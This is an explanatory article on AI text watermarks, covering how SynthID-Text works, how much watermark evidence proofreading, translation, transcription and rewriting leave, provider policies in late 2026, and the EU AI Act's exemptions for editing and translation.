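# Should AI text watermarks apply when a model only edits, translates or transcribes a user's text?

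## What a text watermark is, and why the task matters

A text watermark is a pattern that a language model's provider adds to the model's choice of words. Readers cannot see it, but a program with the right secret key can usually detect it if the passage is long enough. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed an early version in 2022. Large AI companies have been adding watermarks to their models' text since August 2026, mainly because Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act now requires them to mark AI output in a machine-readable form. The Act exempts some kinds of editing help, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, marks everything its current models write, including translations of human-written text.

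A student uses the same model three times in one evening. She asks it to correct the spelling and grammar in an essay she wrote in Portuguese, then to translate the corrected essay into English. For a different course, she gives it only an essay title and asks for a thousand words. A teacher then checks all three texts for a watermark. Nearly every word of the corrected essay is the student's own, and the model's changes may be too few to detect. If they are detected, the teacher learns only that software corrected the spelling and grammar, which word processors have done for decades. In the translation, the model chose every English word, but the arguments are the student's. In the third text, the model supplied both the words and the arguments. The check may well come back positive for both the translation and the third text, though most teachers would treat them very differently. An exception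 is a course in English composition, where using the model to translate may itself be misconduct.

### Watermark, key and detector

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it has a list of candidates, some more likely than others. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains watermarking with the example of a sentence about cold weather. The next word is unlikely to be "sugary", but "overcast" and "grey" would both fit, and ordinarily a random number decides between them. With watermarking, that number comes from a secret key combined with the few words just before. Different preceding words give a different result, so the watermark doesn't make the model favour "grey" in general. To anyone without the key, the choices look as random as before.

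The detector is a program that uses the key to work out which choices would have been favoured at each point in a passage, then scores how well the text matches them. Text that someone wrote unaided will match only by chance. Anthropic compares watermarking to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of dice. The game plays the same, but someone who knows pi and has a record of the moves can work out afterwards where they came from. The detector gives a likelihood, which is more reliable for longer passages. Each company has its own key, so a detector for Claude cannot identify text from ChatGPT. The watermark contains no information about the user.

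A watermark can only be added where the model has a choice of words. Once a sentence naming Newton's *Principia Mathematica* has reached "Principia", only one next word is right, so the watermark key can't affect the choice. The model's freedom at each step is called entropy, and it is almost zero in copying but high in open-ended prose. Anthropic writes that if a user asks Claude to fix only grammar and punctuation, the watermark can appear only in the few corrections. The amount of watermarking therefore depends on the task, even under the same company policy.

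People often confuse watermarks with the verbal habits of models, which nobody planted. Anthropic mentions frequent use of the word "quietly" and of sentences of the form "this isn't X, it's Y". Firms such as Pangram sell style-based detectors, which guess at AI involvement from such phrasing and need no key. Habits and watermarks are both statistical fingerprints, meaning measurable patterns in a text that point to the model behind it. But people can pick up the habits from reading a lot of model prose, or may have always written that way, whereas their writing would match a secret key only by luck. A provider can also switch off a watermark for some tasks, but cannot easily do the same with the habits. If Anthropic stopped marking translations, a style-based detector might still flag the student's English essay.

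File metadata is separate from a watermark. When Claude produces an image or another supported file, Anthropic attaches a Content Credential, a signed note that follows an open standard called C2PA and records that Claude made or processed the file. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that, for images, metadata can hold detailed context about how a file was made but can be lost through uploads, format changes and screenshots, while a watermark holds less information but survives more of these. The weakness of metadata is severe for text, because someone who copies a paragraph out of a chat window doesn't copy a file, whereas a watermark is carried in the words themselves. However, a signed record can include what the software did, such as "translated", which the kind of watermark Anthropic describes cannot.

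### From proofreading to writing

In a transformation task, the user supplies content and asks the model to change its form, as in proofreading, translation or transcription. In a generation task, the user asks for new content. Clearly, the student's first two requests are transformation tasks and her third is a generation task.

Other requests are harder. If she asks the model to proofread her 800-word essay, it changes a dozen words. If she asks it to polish the prose, it may recast every third sentence. If she asks it to "make this sound professional", it may rewrite every sentence but keep all her claims. A summary is almost entirely in the model's wording, and the model has also made a judgement about content by choosing which of her points to drop. If she asks it to "expand these notes to two pages", it starts from her material but adds claims she never made. In practice, users also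 combine tasks in one request, such as translating a text, cutting it by half and adding a closing paragraph for English readers.

The tasks in that list vary in the share of the words that the model picks and the share of the content that it supplies. Both shares are low for proofreading and high for writing from a bare title. They diverge most in translation, where the model picks all of the words but supplies almost none of the content. When a model transcribes a clear recording, it outputs every word, but the speaker has already fixed nearly all of them, so few word choices are left to carry a watermark.

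The watermark tracks the first quantity, while a reader who asks whether AI wrote something usually has the second in mind. Anthropic says it marks translations because Claude chooses every word of them. This describes the mechanism correctly, but it doesn't settle whether a translation should carry the same mark as an essay written from scratch.

The same gap shows up outside classrooms. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* describes press offices that use Claude only to clean up, translate or format a release their own staff drafted, and that could mark it with an AI signature by doing so. That risk follows directly from how the watermark works when the release is translated. It is much less likely, on Anthropic's account, when the release is only lightly cleaned up, though a long text and more extensive edits would change that.

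### Who marks what in December 2026

Anthropic has gone furthest. Its help article *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed nineteen watermarked models in early December, from the new Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 back to Opus 3. Anthropic marks all text from these models, in every Claude product and every country where it offers them, including when customers use Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. This is uniform marking, meaning one policy for all of a model's text output, whatever the task. But for six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable when a developer changes the settings that control how freely the model samples its words.

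Anthropic applied the watermark worldwide mainly for a practical reason. It explained in August that it had no "durable way to scope it by region" at launch, and said it would keep looking at alternatives. The detector is in private preview. Regulators, police, news organisations, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and civil society groups in the EU can ask for access, as can some business customers who must check their own output. The student could not apply for access, though their university could.

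OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, moved later and more narrowly. In August its help page on provenance listed signals for images and audio, and OpenAI still described marking text as a goal. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), published on 5 October, calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". The company's own method is called textGrain. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to watermark eligible text from ChatGPT and from Codex, its coding agent, in the EU within weeks. Under the plan, businesses that build on OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API) could switch the watermark on for select models anywhere in the world, but it would be off by default. Researchers and expert organisations could apply to use the detector, and OpenAI would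 decide case by case.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT will soon start secretly watermarking its answers* pointed out that users in the United States and Britain would notice nothing. Its columnist had thought Anthropic's worldwide rollout was "a bit of an overreaction".

OpenAI has not defined "eligible", and Rijo found that the documents name neither the models nor the criteria that make a piece of output eligible. Eligibility probably has little to do with what people pay, since Sharma (2026), in *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark*, reported that the rollout covers all plans. It could instead depend on the model, the product feature, the length of the answer or the kind of task. If it depends on the task, OpenAI may already have a form of task-dependent marking, in which the watermark is switched off, weakened or relabelled for some requests. The model or the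 feature seems more likely, because those are ordinary engineering limits, but OpenAI's wording is also consistent with eligibility that depends on the task.

It is also unclear how far the rollout has progressed. On 6 November the Japanese company Timewell (2026) still described it on its blog as under way, and in mid-November OpenAI's main page on provenance carried the October notice, with no mention of completion. The timing matters because providers had until 2 December to bring models from before August into line with the EU rules, as Axios reported. For now, a translation that ChatGPT produces for a user in Lisbon may carry a mark, and the user has no public tool to check.

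Google DeepMind invented SynthID-Text, the watermarking method that Anthropic uses. It published the method in *Nature* in 2024, after serving watermarked answers to a portion of Gemini users and comparing their ratings with those for unmarked answers. Google already uses SynthID-Text in Gemini, according to 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, a China Science Daily article about OpenAI's launch. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, pointed to SynthID as part of Google's work on transparency. Gemini's text therefore very probably carries a watermark. Google's public checker accepts images, video and audio but not pasted text, according to Vappingo's company blog, which is not the strongest source. If it is right, the public cannot test whether Google treats a corrected or translated paragraph differently.

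The French company Mistral published a watermarking method of its own, Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, on 2 December.

All of these companies have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content. *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (European Commission, 2026) explains that a company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does. Section 1 of the Code covers marking and detection by providers, and signatories take on all its commitments or none. The European Commission's list of signatories (2026) had 266 names on 18 November, 103 of them for Section 1, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

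Meta is on the Commission's own list of signatories to the marking code, which is better evidence than the accounts that say it refused to sign. Those accounts have probably confused the marking code with an earlier code for general-purpose AI models, which deals with transparency, copyright and safety. Meta turned down that earlier code in July 2025 (Euronews, 2025).

Anthropic and OpenAI accepted the same commitments, but one marks text worldwide and the other only in the EU. The Code evidently leaves companies some room to decide where to apply the mark.

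### How much of the use is transformation

The best figures suggest that people often ask models to work on their own text, as the student did with the translation, so the harm from a uniform rule could be widespread. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025), a US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by OpenAI researchers and academic economists, used automated classifiers to sort messages from about 1.1 million conversations on consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. Writing was the most common use at work, at about 40% of work-related messages in June 2025. Roughly two thirds of all writing requests asked ChatGPT to modify text the user had supplied rather than write new text.

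That two thirds is best taken as an upper limit on transformation in the strict sense, and the true share may be nearer to half. The figure combines three categories. The largest, editing or critiquing supplied text, made up about a tenth of all ChatGPT messages, not just those about writing. Translation made up between 4% and 5%. The rest is generating arguments or summaries, and an argument is not obviously a transformation of anything. Without that category, the share drops to a little over half. The figure also includes critiques, which are new prose about the user's text that the user will probably read and not pass on.

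The paper also counts messages, not words, which may bias its figures in the opposite direction, because one request to translate a forty-page contract yields more text than dozens of short emails. Its data stop in mid-2025 and leave out business accounts and the API, where companies run translation and document processing in bulk. There is no comparable number for Claude; Anthropic says only, in its help article, that people "often" use it to proofread, translate, summarise or convert files.

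Even at half, transformation is too common to treat as an edge case. But much of the editing is so light that little or no watermark would survive in it, so the people whose own work comes back with a detectable watermark will mostly be those who asked for a translation or a heavy rewrite. Many of them will have asked because they were writing in a second language.

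## How much of a mark each task leaves

How much evidence a detector gets depends on how many words the model wrote and how freely it could choose each one. In a translation, the model picks every word, but the original rules out most of the alternatives. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, the method on which Claude's watermark is based, in enough detail to roughly estimate the amount of evidence.

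### SynthID-Text step by step

Suppose the model is translating the student's essay from Portuguese and has written "most readers found the argument". The next word could be "convincing" or "persuasive". SynthID-Text chooses the word through a small knockout tournament instead of the usual random pick.

The software first combines the secret key with the last four tokens, in this case "readers found the argument", to produce a seed, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same key and tokens. The seed gives every word in the model's vocabulary a score of 0 or 1, with equal probability, for each round of the tournament. "Convincing" might score 0 in the first round and 1 in the second, while "persuasive" scores 1 in both. After four different tokens, both words would get new scores.

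Then the software draws the competitors from the model's own probabilities. Dathathri and colleagues illustrate this with three rounds and eight competitors. If the model gives "convincing" 60% and "persuasive" 40%, the eight might be five copies of "convincing" and three of "persuasive". A word the model would hardly ever use will rarely be drawn, however high its scores. The software pairs the competitors at random. In each pair the word with the higher first-round score goes through, and a coin toss settles ties. The software then compares the four winners in pairs by their second-round scores, and the last two by their third-round scores. The overall winner becomes the next word of the translation.

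The detector needs the text and the key, but not the model. At each position, it recomputes the seed from the preceding four tokens and looks up the scores of the word that follows. It then averages these scores across every word and every round. Text written without the key averages about one half because its words were chosen independently of the scores. Watermarked text averages higher because high-scoring words tended to win.

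When the model has only one possible next word, all eight competitors in the tournament are that word. It wins whatever its scores are, so even with the watermark on, its scores are no higher on average than in human-written text. The detector still counts these forced words because it cannot distinguish them from words that had alternatives, and they pull the average back towards one half.

The software also skips the tournament wherever the same four tokens have already appeared in the answer, because reusing a seed could make the model repeat itself. A contract full of stock phrases will therefore carry a slightly weaker watermark.

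### A calculation with one round

With a single round and two competitors, the strength of the watermark depends on c, the chance that the two draws give the same word. This chance is high when entropy is low. It is 1 if only one word is possible, 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 if the model gives one word a 90% probability and another 10%, and close to 0 if very many words are equally likely.

When the two draws give the same word, its score averages 1/2. When they give different words, the winner scores 0 only if both words do, which happens a quarter of the time, so the winner's score averages 3/4. Putting the two cases together, the expected score is

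c × 1/2 + (1 − c) × 3/4 = 1/2 + (1 − c)/4.

*Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the same round that works directly on the model's probabilities. If q is the total probability of all the words that score 1, the round raises it to 2q − q². The average of 2q − q² over all possible scores is again 1/2 + (1 − c)/4.

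Each watermarked word thus adds (1 − c)/4 on average to what chance would give. Over n words the total excess is n(1 − c)/4. In unmarked text every score is a coin toss with a standard deviation of 1/2, so the total varies by chance with a standard deviation of √n/2. Dividing the excess by this gives the z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a watermarked text should stand out:

z = √n(1 − c)/2.

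If a detector reports a watermark only when z is above 3.09, it will flag about one unmarked text in 1,000 by chance. The table applies the formula with illustrative values of c and treats each word as one token.

| Text | Words | c | Expected z | Share of such texts above 3.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended prose | 800 | 0.5 | 7.1 | nearly all |
| Translation | 800 | 0.8 | 2.8 | about 40% |
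| Translation | 2,000 | 0.8 | 4.5 | about 92% |
| Proofreading | 800 | 0.995 | 0.07 | about 0.1% |

The value for proofreading is calculated for a model that makes eight corrections in 800 words, choosing between two equally likely options each time, and copies everything else. The detector is then barely more likely to flag the proofread essay than an essay the model never touched.

Under the formula, a longer text can make up for a lack of freedom. The expected z reaches the threshold after about 150 words of open-ended prose, 950 words of translation or 1.5 million words of proofreading. Because z grows only with the square root of the length, a task that leaves half the freedom needs four times as many words.

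### Why more rounds help translations but not corrections

Real systems use many rounds. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30, which gives the detector 30 scores per word instead of one. These scores provide less than 30 times as much evidence, because each round uses up some of the model's freedom. After the first round, words that scored 1 are more probable, so two competitors in the next round are more likely to be the same word. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) proves that this loss is unavoidable in all existing watermarks that stack rounds in this way while leaving the model's average word probabilities unchanged.

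For a choice between two equally likely words, the second round adds seven eighths as much evidence as the first. With two rounds, the expected z for an 800-word translation rises from 2.8 to between 3.7 and 4, depending on how the model's freedom to choose words is spread over the text, and most such translations would cross the threshold. The one-round figures probably understate how much evidence a real detector can find in a translation.

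They do not understate it by much for proofreading. Even if all 30 rounds added as much as the first, which is impossible, z would grow only by a factor of the square root of 30, from 0.07 to about 0.4. No round can add to the mark on copied words, because the model has no freedom in choosing them.

Detection also depends on how the detector combines the scores. Dathathri and colleagues describe a version that gives the rounds different weights and another that learns from examples of marked and unmarked text, and some of their alternatives outperform the plain average. If the score works as a statistical test, its false positive rate can be calculated. *TextSeal* (2026), which introduces a competing watermark, evaluates SynthID-Text with a z-score of this kind instead of the learned detector. Anthropic's public articles do not give its number of rounds, scoring method or threshold, so outsiders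 cannot calculate exact figures for Claude.

Researchers noticed early on that ordinary requests leave less room for a watermark than free text. In *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) tested a different watermark on three small models. With OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, they could reliably detect it in as few as 35 tokens, at a false positive rate of one in 100, even after randomly changing 40% to 50% of the tokens. When they gave Alpaca-7B typical user instructions, its answers were longer, with a median of about 100 tokens, but they could detect the watermark in only about a quarter of them at the same false positive rate. They attributed the difference to lower entropy. These models are long out of date, but newer ones may well have less freedom in choosing words. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models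 tend to be more certain of the next word, and that training on human feedback can make them more certain still.

### Proofreading

When Anthropic announced its watermark, the radio host Erick Erickson complained that he had switched from Grammarly to Claude for proofreading and that his own writing would now be marked as Claude's work. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied in GeekWire that Erickson was mistaken, because when someone asks Claude to fix the punctuation in a paragraph, it has to reproduce that person's words, which leaves nowhere to put a watermark.

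Anthropic is slightly more cautious, saying the corrections "might not be enough" to make Claude's involvement detectable, depending on how long the text is and how heavily Claude edits it.

The calculation supports Etzioni for texts of ordinary length. Many corrections leave the model no choice, since a misspelt word usually has one correct spelling. It can mend a clumsy sentence in several ways, but a handful of such choices is too few to detect among hundreds of copied words. Detection improves very slowly with length. In the one-round calculation, an 80,000-word novel proofread at the same rate would reach a z of only 0.7. Many rounds might raise that score, so a whole book could conceivably carry a faint trace.

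To ignore the copied words and look only at the corrections, a detector would need the student's original draft. Without it, her own words can look like free choices by the model. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) tried something close to this in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* Their detector ran a language model over the finished text to estimate how free each word choice had been, then left out the words with little freedom. This brought only modest gains.

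How much the model rewrites matters more than what the task is called. If a user asks a model to "clean up" an 800-word press release and it chooses 100 new words, each from two equally likely options, z is about 0.9 after one round, more than ten times the figure for light proofreading. After thirty rounds, z could be at most 4.8 and would probably be well below that, so the detector might or might not report a watermark. The worry Axios described about press offices using Claude to tidy their own drafts is therefore reasonable for heavy edits, and users do not always know beforehand how much the model will change.

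### Transcription

A transcript of a clear recording should carry about as little watermark as a proofread essay, because the model rarely has a choice of words. It has some choice where a speaker mumbles a name, or where it can write either "gonna" or "going to".

Transcription software also sometimes invents words that nobody said, especially during silence or background noise. Nothing in the recording constrains these words, so if the model samples them with a watermark, they will carry much of the transcript's watermark evidence. There will usually be too little of it for a detector to catch the invention. An invented sentence of 15 words, with c at 0.5, raises the z-score of an 800-word transcript by only about 0.1 in the one-round calculation.

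Many transcripts carry no watermark because they come from a dedicated speech recogniser, which has none unless its developer adds one. Some recognisers always take the most probable word, and SynthID-Text can't watermark their output because it works by replacing a random choice. If the student runs an interview through such a program and then asks Claude to remove the hesitations and add punctuation, only Claude's changes can carry its watermark.

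All this follows from how the method works, not from measurements. Anthropic's article on the watermark discusses proofreading and translation but not transcription.

### Translation

Translation was one of the first uses of watermarks for machine-written text. Fernandez and colleagues trace these watermarks to a 2011 method that Google Translate presumably used to keep its output out of future training data. The method made the system favour translations with certain features, which a statistical test could later detect.

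More recent experiments show that translation is much harder to mark than free writing. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (Le, Ritter and Goyal, 2026) tested five watermarks on several tasks. The best known, KGW, splits the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list at every step and makes green words more likely. When Llama-2-7B-Chat continued news articles, KGW detected 92% of its texts, with a false positive rate of 1% on human writing. When another small model, Gemma-2-4B, translated passages of eight to ten sentences from German into English, KGW detected 11% of the translations. The watermark did not make the translations worse. Their COMET score, an automatic measure of how well a translation conveys the meaning, was 87.7 with the watermark and 87.1 without it.

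Since the two tasks used different models, some of that gap may come from the models rather than the tasks. But Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer*, found a gap in the same direction when they kept the model the same. They tested 12 existing watermarks, including SynthID-Text, on Qwen3-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. With both models, all 12 were harder to detect in translations than in open-ended text. For example, SynthID-Text with Qwen3 had an AUC of 87.6% on open-ended text and 78.2% on German-English translation. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen watermarked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

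These results are for short passages or are averages over a test set, and they may differ for longer texts. KGW's AUC on the paragraph translations in the study by Le and colleagues was 72.1%, which corresponds to a z of roughly 0.8 if the scores follow a bell curve. If z grows with the square root of the length, a translation ten times as long would reach about 2.6. That would catch most such translations at a false positive rate of one in 100, but only about a third at one in 1,000. A forty-page contract should be easy to detect at either rate. The extrapolation is rough, since KGW is not the watermark in Claude and Gemma-2-4B is a tiny model by current standards.

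Whether it carries over to today's models depends mostly on c, the chance that two draws give the same word. If a leading model's translations are so predictable that c is 0.95 instead of 0.8, a 2,000-word translation has a z of only 1.1 after one round, though more rounds would raise it. The provider can easily measure this by running its detector on its own translations, but outsiders mostly have to guess. Anthropic marks translations on the grounds that Claude chooses every word, but that is little evidence of how often Claude had more than one plausible word to choose from.

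The weak results also reflect the type of watermark. KGW and SynthID-Text act on one word at a time, but much of a translator's freedom is in how to structure the sentence. Once a translation has begun with "Although the committee", the words that follow may be nearly forced, but the model could have begun differently. Le and colleagues therefore built SeqMark, which works on whole sentences. It converts each candidate sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, uses a key to divide the possible meanings into accepted and rejected regions, and has the model generate new candidates until one falls in an accepted region.

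Earlier methods of this kind worked poorly on translation because good translations of the same sentence mean nearly the same thing. They tended to land in one region, so either all of them were acceptable or none were. SeqMark first samples 50 likely translations, works out their average position and subtracts it. This leaves only the differences between them, so the good candidates spread over many regions. At the same false positive rate, SeqMark detected all of the eight-to-ten-sentence translations, compared with 11% for KGW, and the quality scores were as good as without a watermark.

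SeqMark's detector needs access to the language model and has to reproduce the sampled translations, whereas SynthID-Text's needs only the key. A version that predicts the average instead of sampling it avoids this but detects less. The researchers also warn that paraphrasing might remove the mark more easily than with earlier sentence-level methods. Still, the result means that short translations escape detection because of the current method, which a provider could change without changing its policy on what to mark.

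### What the watermark costs in quality

A user who only wants a faithful translation has no reason to accept a worse one, so it matters whether watermarking lowers quality. In theory, SynthID-Text should have very little effect when each match in the tournament it uses to select a word has two competitors. Both are equally likely to have the higher score, so on average over the random scores, every word keeps the probability the model gave it. Dathathri and colleagues tested the effect on about 20 million Gemini responses, roughly half of them from a watermarked model. The rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, well within chance. Human raters also compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side and found no significant difference in correctness or four other qualities.

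Liu and colleagues got much worse results. In their tests with Qwen3, SynthID-Text lowered the BLEU score for translation, a measure of overlap with a human reference translation, from 7.85 to 6.95. Accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 70% to 52%. Losses that large would be surprising from a method that leaves average probabilities unchanged. SynthID-Text also has a stronger setting, with more than two competitors per match, which makes the watermark easier to detect but lowers text quality. A difference in settings may explain the conflicting results.

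Even without a watermark, the 32-billion-parameter model in the Liu study had a BLEU score of only 7.85, while the far smaller model that Le and colleagues used for paragraphs scored 39.2. The two studies used different test sets, but a gap that wide suggests that the Liu study's setup did not measure ordinary translation quality well. The study's comparison of detection rates across tasks is more useful than its estimate of the damage.

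The Gemini experiment has a weakness too, because it pooled all kinds of requests. A small loss of quality in translations alone might not have shown up in the overall result. Such a loss is unlikely according to the theory, but a provider that marks every translation could check for it and publish ratings for translations alone.

### Summaries and rewriting

A summary usually leaves the model more freedom per word than a translation, because the model chooses which points to include as well as how to word them. But summaries are short. With an illustrative c of 0.6, a 150-word summary has an expected z of 2.4 after one round, which is below the threshold, while a 1,000-word summary reaches 6.3.

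Le and colleagues tested very short summaries of news articles, again with Llama-2-7B-Chat. KGW caught only 30% of the watermarked summaries, and 15% of the texts it flagged had no watermark. SeqMark caught all of them, but 19% of its flags were wrong, which would be far too many for a teacher or an editor. Neither method is dependable on a text of only one or two sentences.

The most detailed evidence on rewriting comes from Fernandez and colleagues at Meta. They wanted to add watermarks to existing documents, for instance to protect copyrighted books, so they had a language model rephrase the text while sampling with a watermark. They instructed the model to strictly preserve the meaning, style and structure. This resembles a user's request for a thorough polish, except that the user's model might leave more sentences unchanged.

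On literary prose the watermark was often strong. In one example, Llama-3.2-3B rephrased the scene in *A Christmas Carol* where Scrooge tells the ghost that he does not believe in it. The rewrite kept the speakers, the order and most of the jokes, but an unmarked text would have had about a one in 59,000 chance of scoring as high. A short rewrite can therefore carry a clear mark even when every idea in it is someone else's. The example used Gumbel-max, which is older than SynthID-Text but gave a better balance of quality and detection in the study when the models sampled normally.

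The strength of the watermark depended heavily on temperature, a setting that makes less likely words more or less common. Fernandez and colleagues also had Llama-3.1-8B rephrase Wikipedia paragraphs, and looked at outputs of 400 to 600 tokens. At a temperature of 1.0, the median English text had a score that chance would produce about once in 6,500 cases. At 0.8 it was about once in 68, which is far too weak for a threshold of one in 1,000. French texts had weaker watermarks, at about once in 640 at 1.0 and once in six or seven at 0.8. Two users who make the same request through different products could therefore get quite different amounts of watermark if the products use different temperatures.

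Larger models preserved the meaning better but left less of a mark, and the researchers reached high detection strengths only with the smaller ones. The difference was clearest in computer code, where a rewrite has to keep the program working. At a false positive rate of one in 1,000, among rewritten programs that still passed their tests, the detector caught between 3% and 29% of those from the 8-billion-parameter Llama, depending on the temperature, and none from the 70-billion-parameter version at any of the three temperatures. Anthropic expects code to carry less of a watermark than most other text, with the model's free choices mainly in places such as comments.

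If this pattern continues, the strongest models of late 2026 may leave weaker marks on rewritten text than these experiments suggest. Even so, a model's rewrite of a long report could be detectable with far less evidence per word than Llama-3.2-3B left when it rephrased 4,000-token excerpts from Dickens in a single pass. Chance would produce the average score in that experiment about once in 10²⁵ cases, even though the model had shortened the text by almost a third.

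### Mixed texts and later changes

People rarely hand in a model's output unchanged. The student might put two translated pages between pages she wrote in English herself. The unmarked pages add chance variation but no evidence of a watermark, so the whole document gets a lower z-score than the translated pages would alone. If 40% of the words come from the translation, the document's z-score is about 63% as high.

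A large watermarked part can still be enough to set off the detector. In *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined a company's published account of a database failure and three watermarked analyses written by Qwen3.5-9B into one document. The analyses made up 2,095 of its 5,454 tokens, or 38%. A test of the whole document found the watermark, but the researchers note that such a result does not show how much of a document is watermarked or where. Their method gives a minimum watermarked share for any passage a reader selects. It works best on long passages, because a single word carries very little evidence.

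Changes that the user makes afterwards also weaken the watermark, by more than the number of changed words would suggest. The scores for each token depend on the four tokens before it, so replacing one token also spoils the scores of the next four. If the student changes one word in ten at random, only about 59% of the words are unchanged and still follow four unchanged words. In the one-round calculation, the expected z of her 2,000-word translation then falls from 4.5 to 2.6, which is below the threshold. A writer who carefully revises a translation may therefore unintentionally remove a watermark that would have remained if she had pasted the text in unread.

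### Tests of systems in use

Nearly all these measurements come from lab tests of small open models. Nobody appears to have published a test of a deployed watermark that breaks the results down by task. Rijo's report on OpenAI's textGrain has a drop in detection to 17% in its headline, but that drop comes after someone changes a quarter of the words, so it reflects later editing rather than the original request. Outside researchers must also apply to Anthropic or OpenAI to use a detector.

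*Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) describes statistical tests that outsiders can run without a watermark's key. The tests send a model many queries and look for the patterns a watermark leaves in its answers. They clearly identified SynthID-Text on Gemma-7B, an open model to which the researchers had added it. The researchers found no sign of it on the programming interface for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was consistent with Google's statement that it had marked the web and app versions. The tests checked only whether a product had a watermark and did not measure how strong the mark was on a translation or a corrected essay.

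Anyone with access to a detector could easily run an independent test by having the model proofread, translate, summarise and rewrite a few hundred human texts, then reporting the detection rate for each task at several lengths. Until someone does this, the laboratory results and the calculation support a fairly firm conclusion about light editing and a less exact one about translation. When the model makes only a few corrections, uniform marking leaves almost no detectable watermark, so an explicit exemption for proofreading would change detection very little. Long translations and heavy rewrites can keep a detectable watermark even though the content came from the user, so a rule that switched the watermark off for those tasks would make a real difference.

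## Where laws and institutions draw the line

Both translations and heavy rewrites can carry a detectable watermark. Current European Commission guidance lets providers leave a faithful translation unmarked but requires them to mark a rewrite that changes the style, structure and meaning of the original. As late as May 2026, the Commission wanted translations marked as well.

### The duty and its exemptions

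Article 50(2) binds providers, meaning those who develop an AI system and offer it in the EU under their own name. It also covers providers based elsewhere if people use the system's output in the EU. Locize's *Is machine-translated content "AI-generated" under the EU AI Act?* (2026), a guide from a company that sells translation software, quotes the core of the duty, which is that outputs must be "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), which contains its guidelines on Article 50, adds that the duty can also cover a document that mixes a person's writing with a model's.

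The Act exempts AI systems that only help with "standard editing". A second exemption covers systems that leave the user's input and its meaning largely unchanged. Both apply only "to the extent" that a system works in this way, so they depend on the task, and a general-purpose chatbot such as Claude can be exempt when it corrects the student's spelling but not when it writes her an essay from a title. The Act also exempts systems that the law authorises for fighting crime.

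Read literally, the second exemption might not cover personal use. It refers to input from the "deployer", which the Act defines as a person or organisation that uses an AI system, except for personal, non-professional use. A student's own essay might therefore not qualify, even though a bank's report would. The Commission's examples make no such distinction, and authorities are unlikely to read the clause that way.

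The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explains that a set of amendments called the AI Omnibus gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. That grace period has now ended. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

National authorities do most of the enforcement. But according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office is responsible when the same company provides both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. Anthropic does this with the Claude app and OpenAI with ChatGPT, so a dispute over whether they must mark translations would probably start with the AI Office.

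### Meaning, style and intent

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what Article 50 means. They took some time to become official. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, said they would apply only once formally adopted, after all the language versions were ready. The page for the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, has 22 translations alongside the English text. InfoEUROPA's *Transparencia sistemas de IA en Europa* (2026), a notice from the University of Valencia's European documentation centre, gives the Official Journal reference as C/2026/6005, dated 12 November.

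The July decision had already approved the content, so the final wording on translation is very probably the same. But companies had to comply with the duty for roughly three months before the guidance on its exemptions formally applied. A company deciding in August whether to mark translations had a good idea of the Commission's view but no official text to rely on.

Paragraph 90 of the July text defines standard editing as preparing existing content for publication or distribution without generating new content. Small changes to grammar, readability, layout or accessibility qualify. Editing is no longer standard if it changes the content "in a material way" that affects its "meaning, style or intent".

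Under paragraph 91, which covers the other exemption, an alteration is substantial if the system has significantly manipulated the input or its semantics. This has to be assessed case by case, based on the format, the type of content, the style and any changes that affect meaning, style or intent.

The European Commission then gives examples. Among text tasks it exempts:

- spelling and grammar correction
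- "linguistic and minor stylistic polishing" that leaves the substance, meaning, style and message unchanged
- changes of format
- translation
- transcription of conversations
- assistive technology that helps people with disabilities to communicate, where it only transforms what the person has expressed

Summaries need a mark. So does paraphrasing or rewriting that changes "style, structure and meaning" by more than grammatical and minor stylistic correction.

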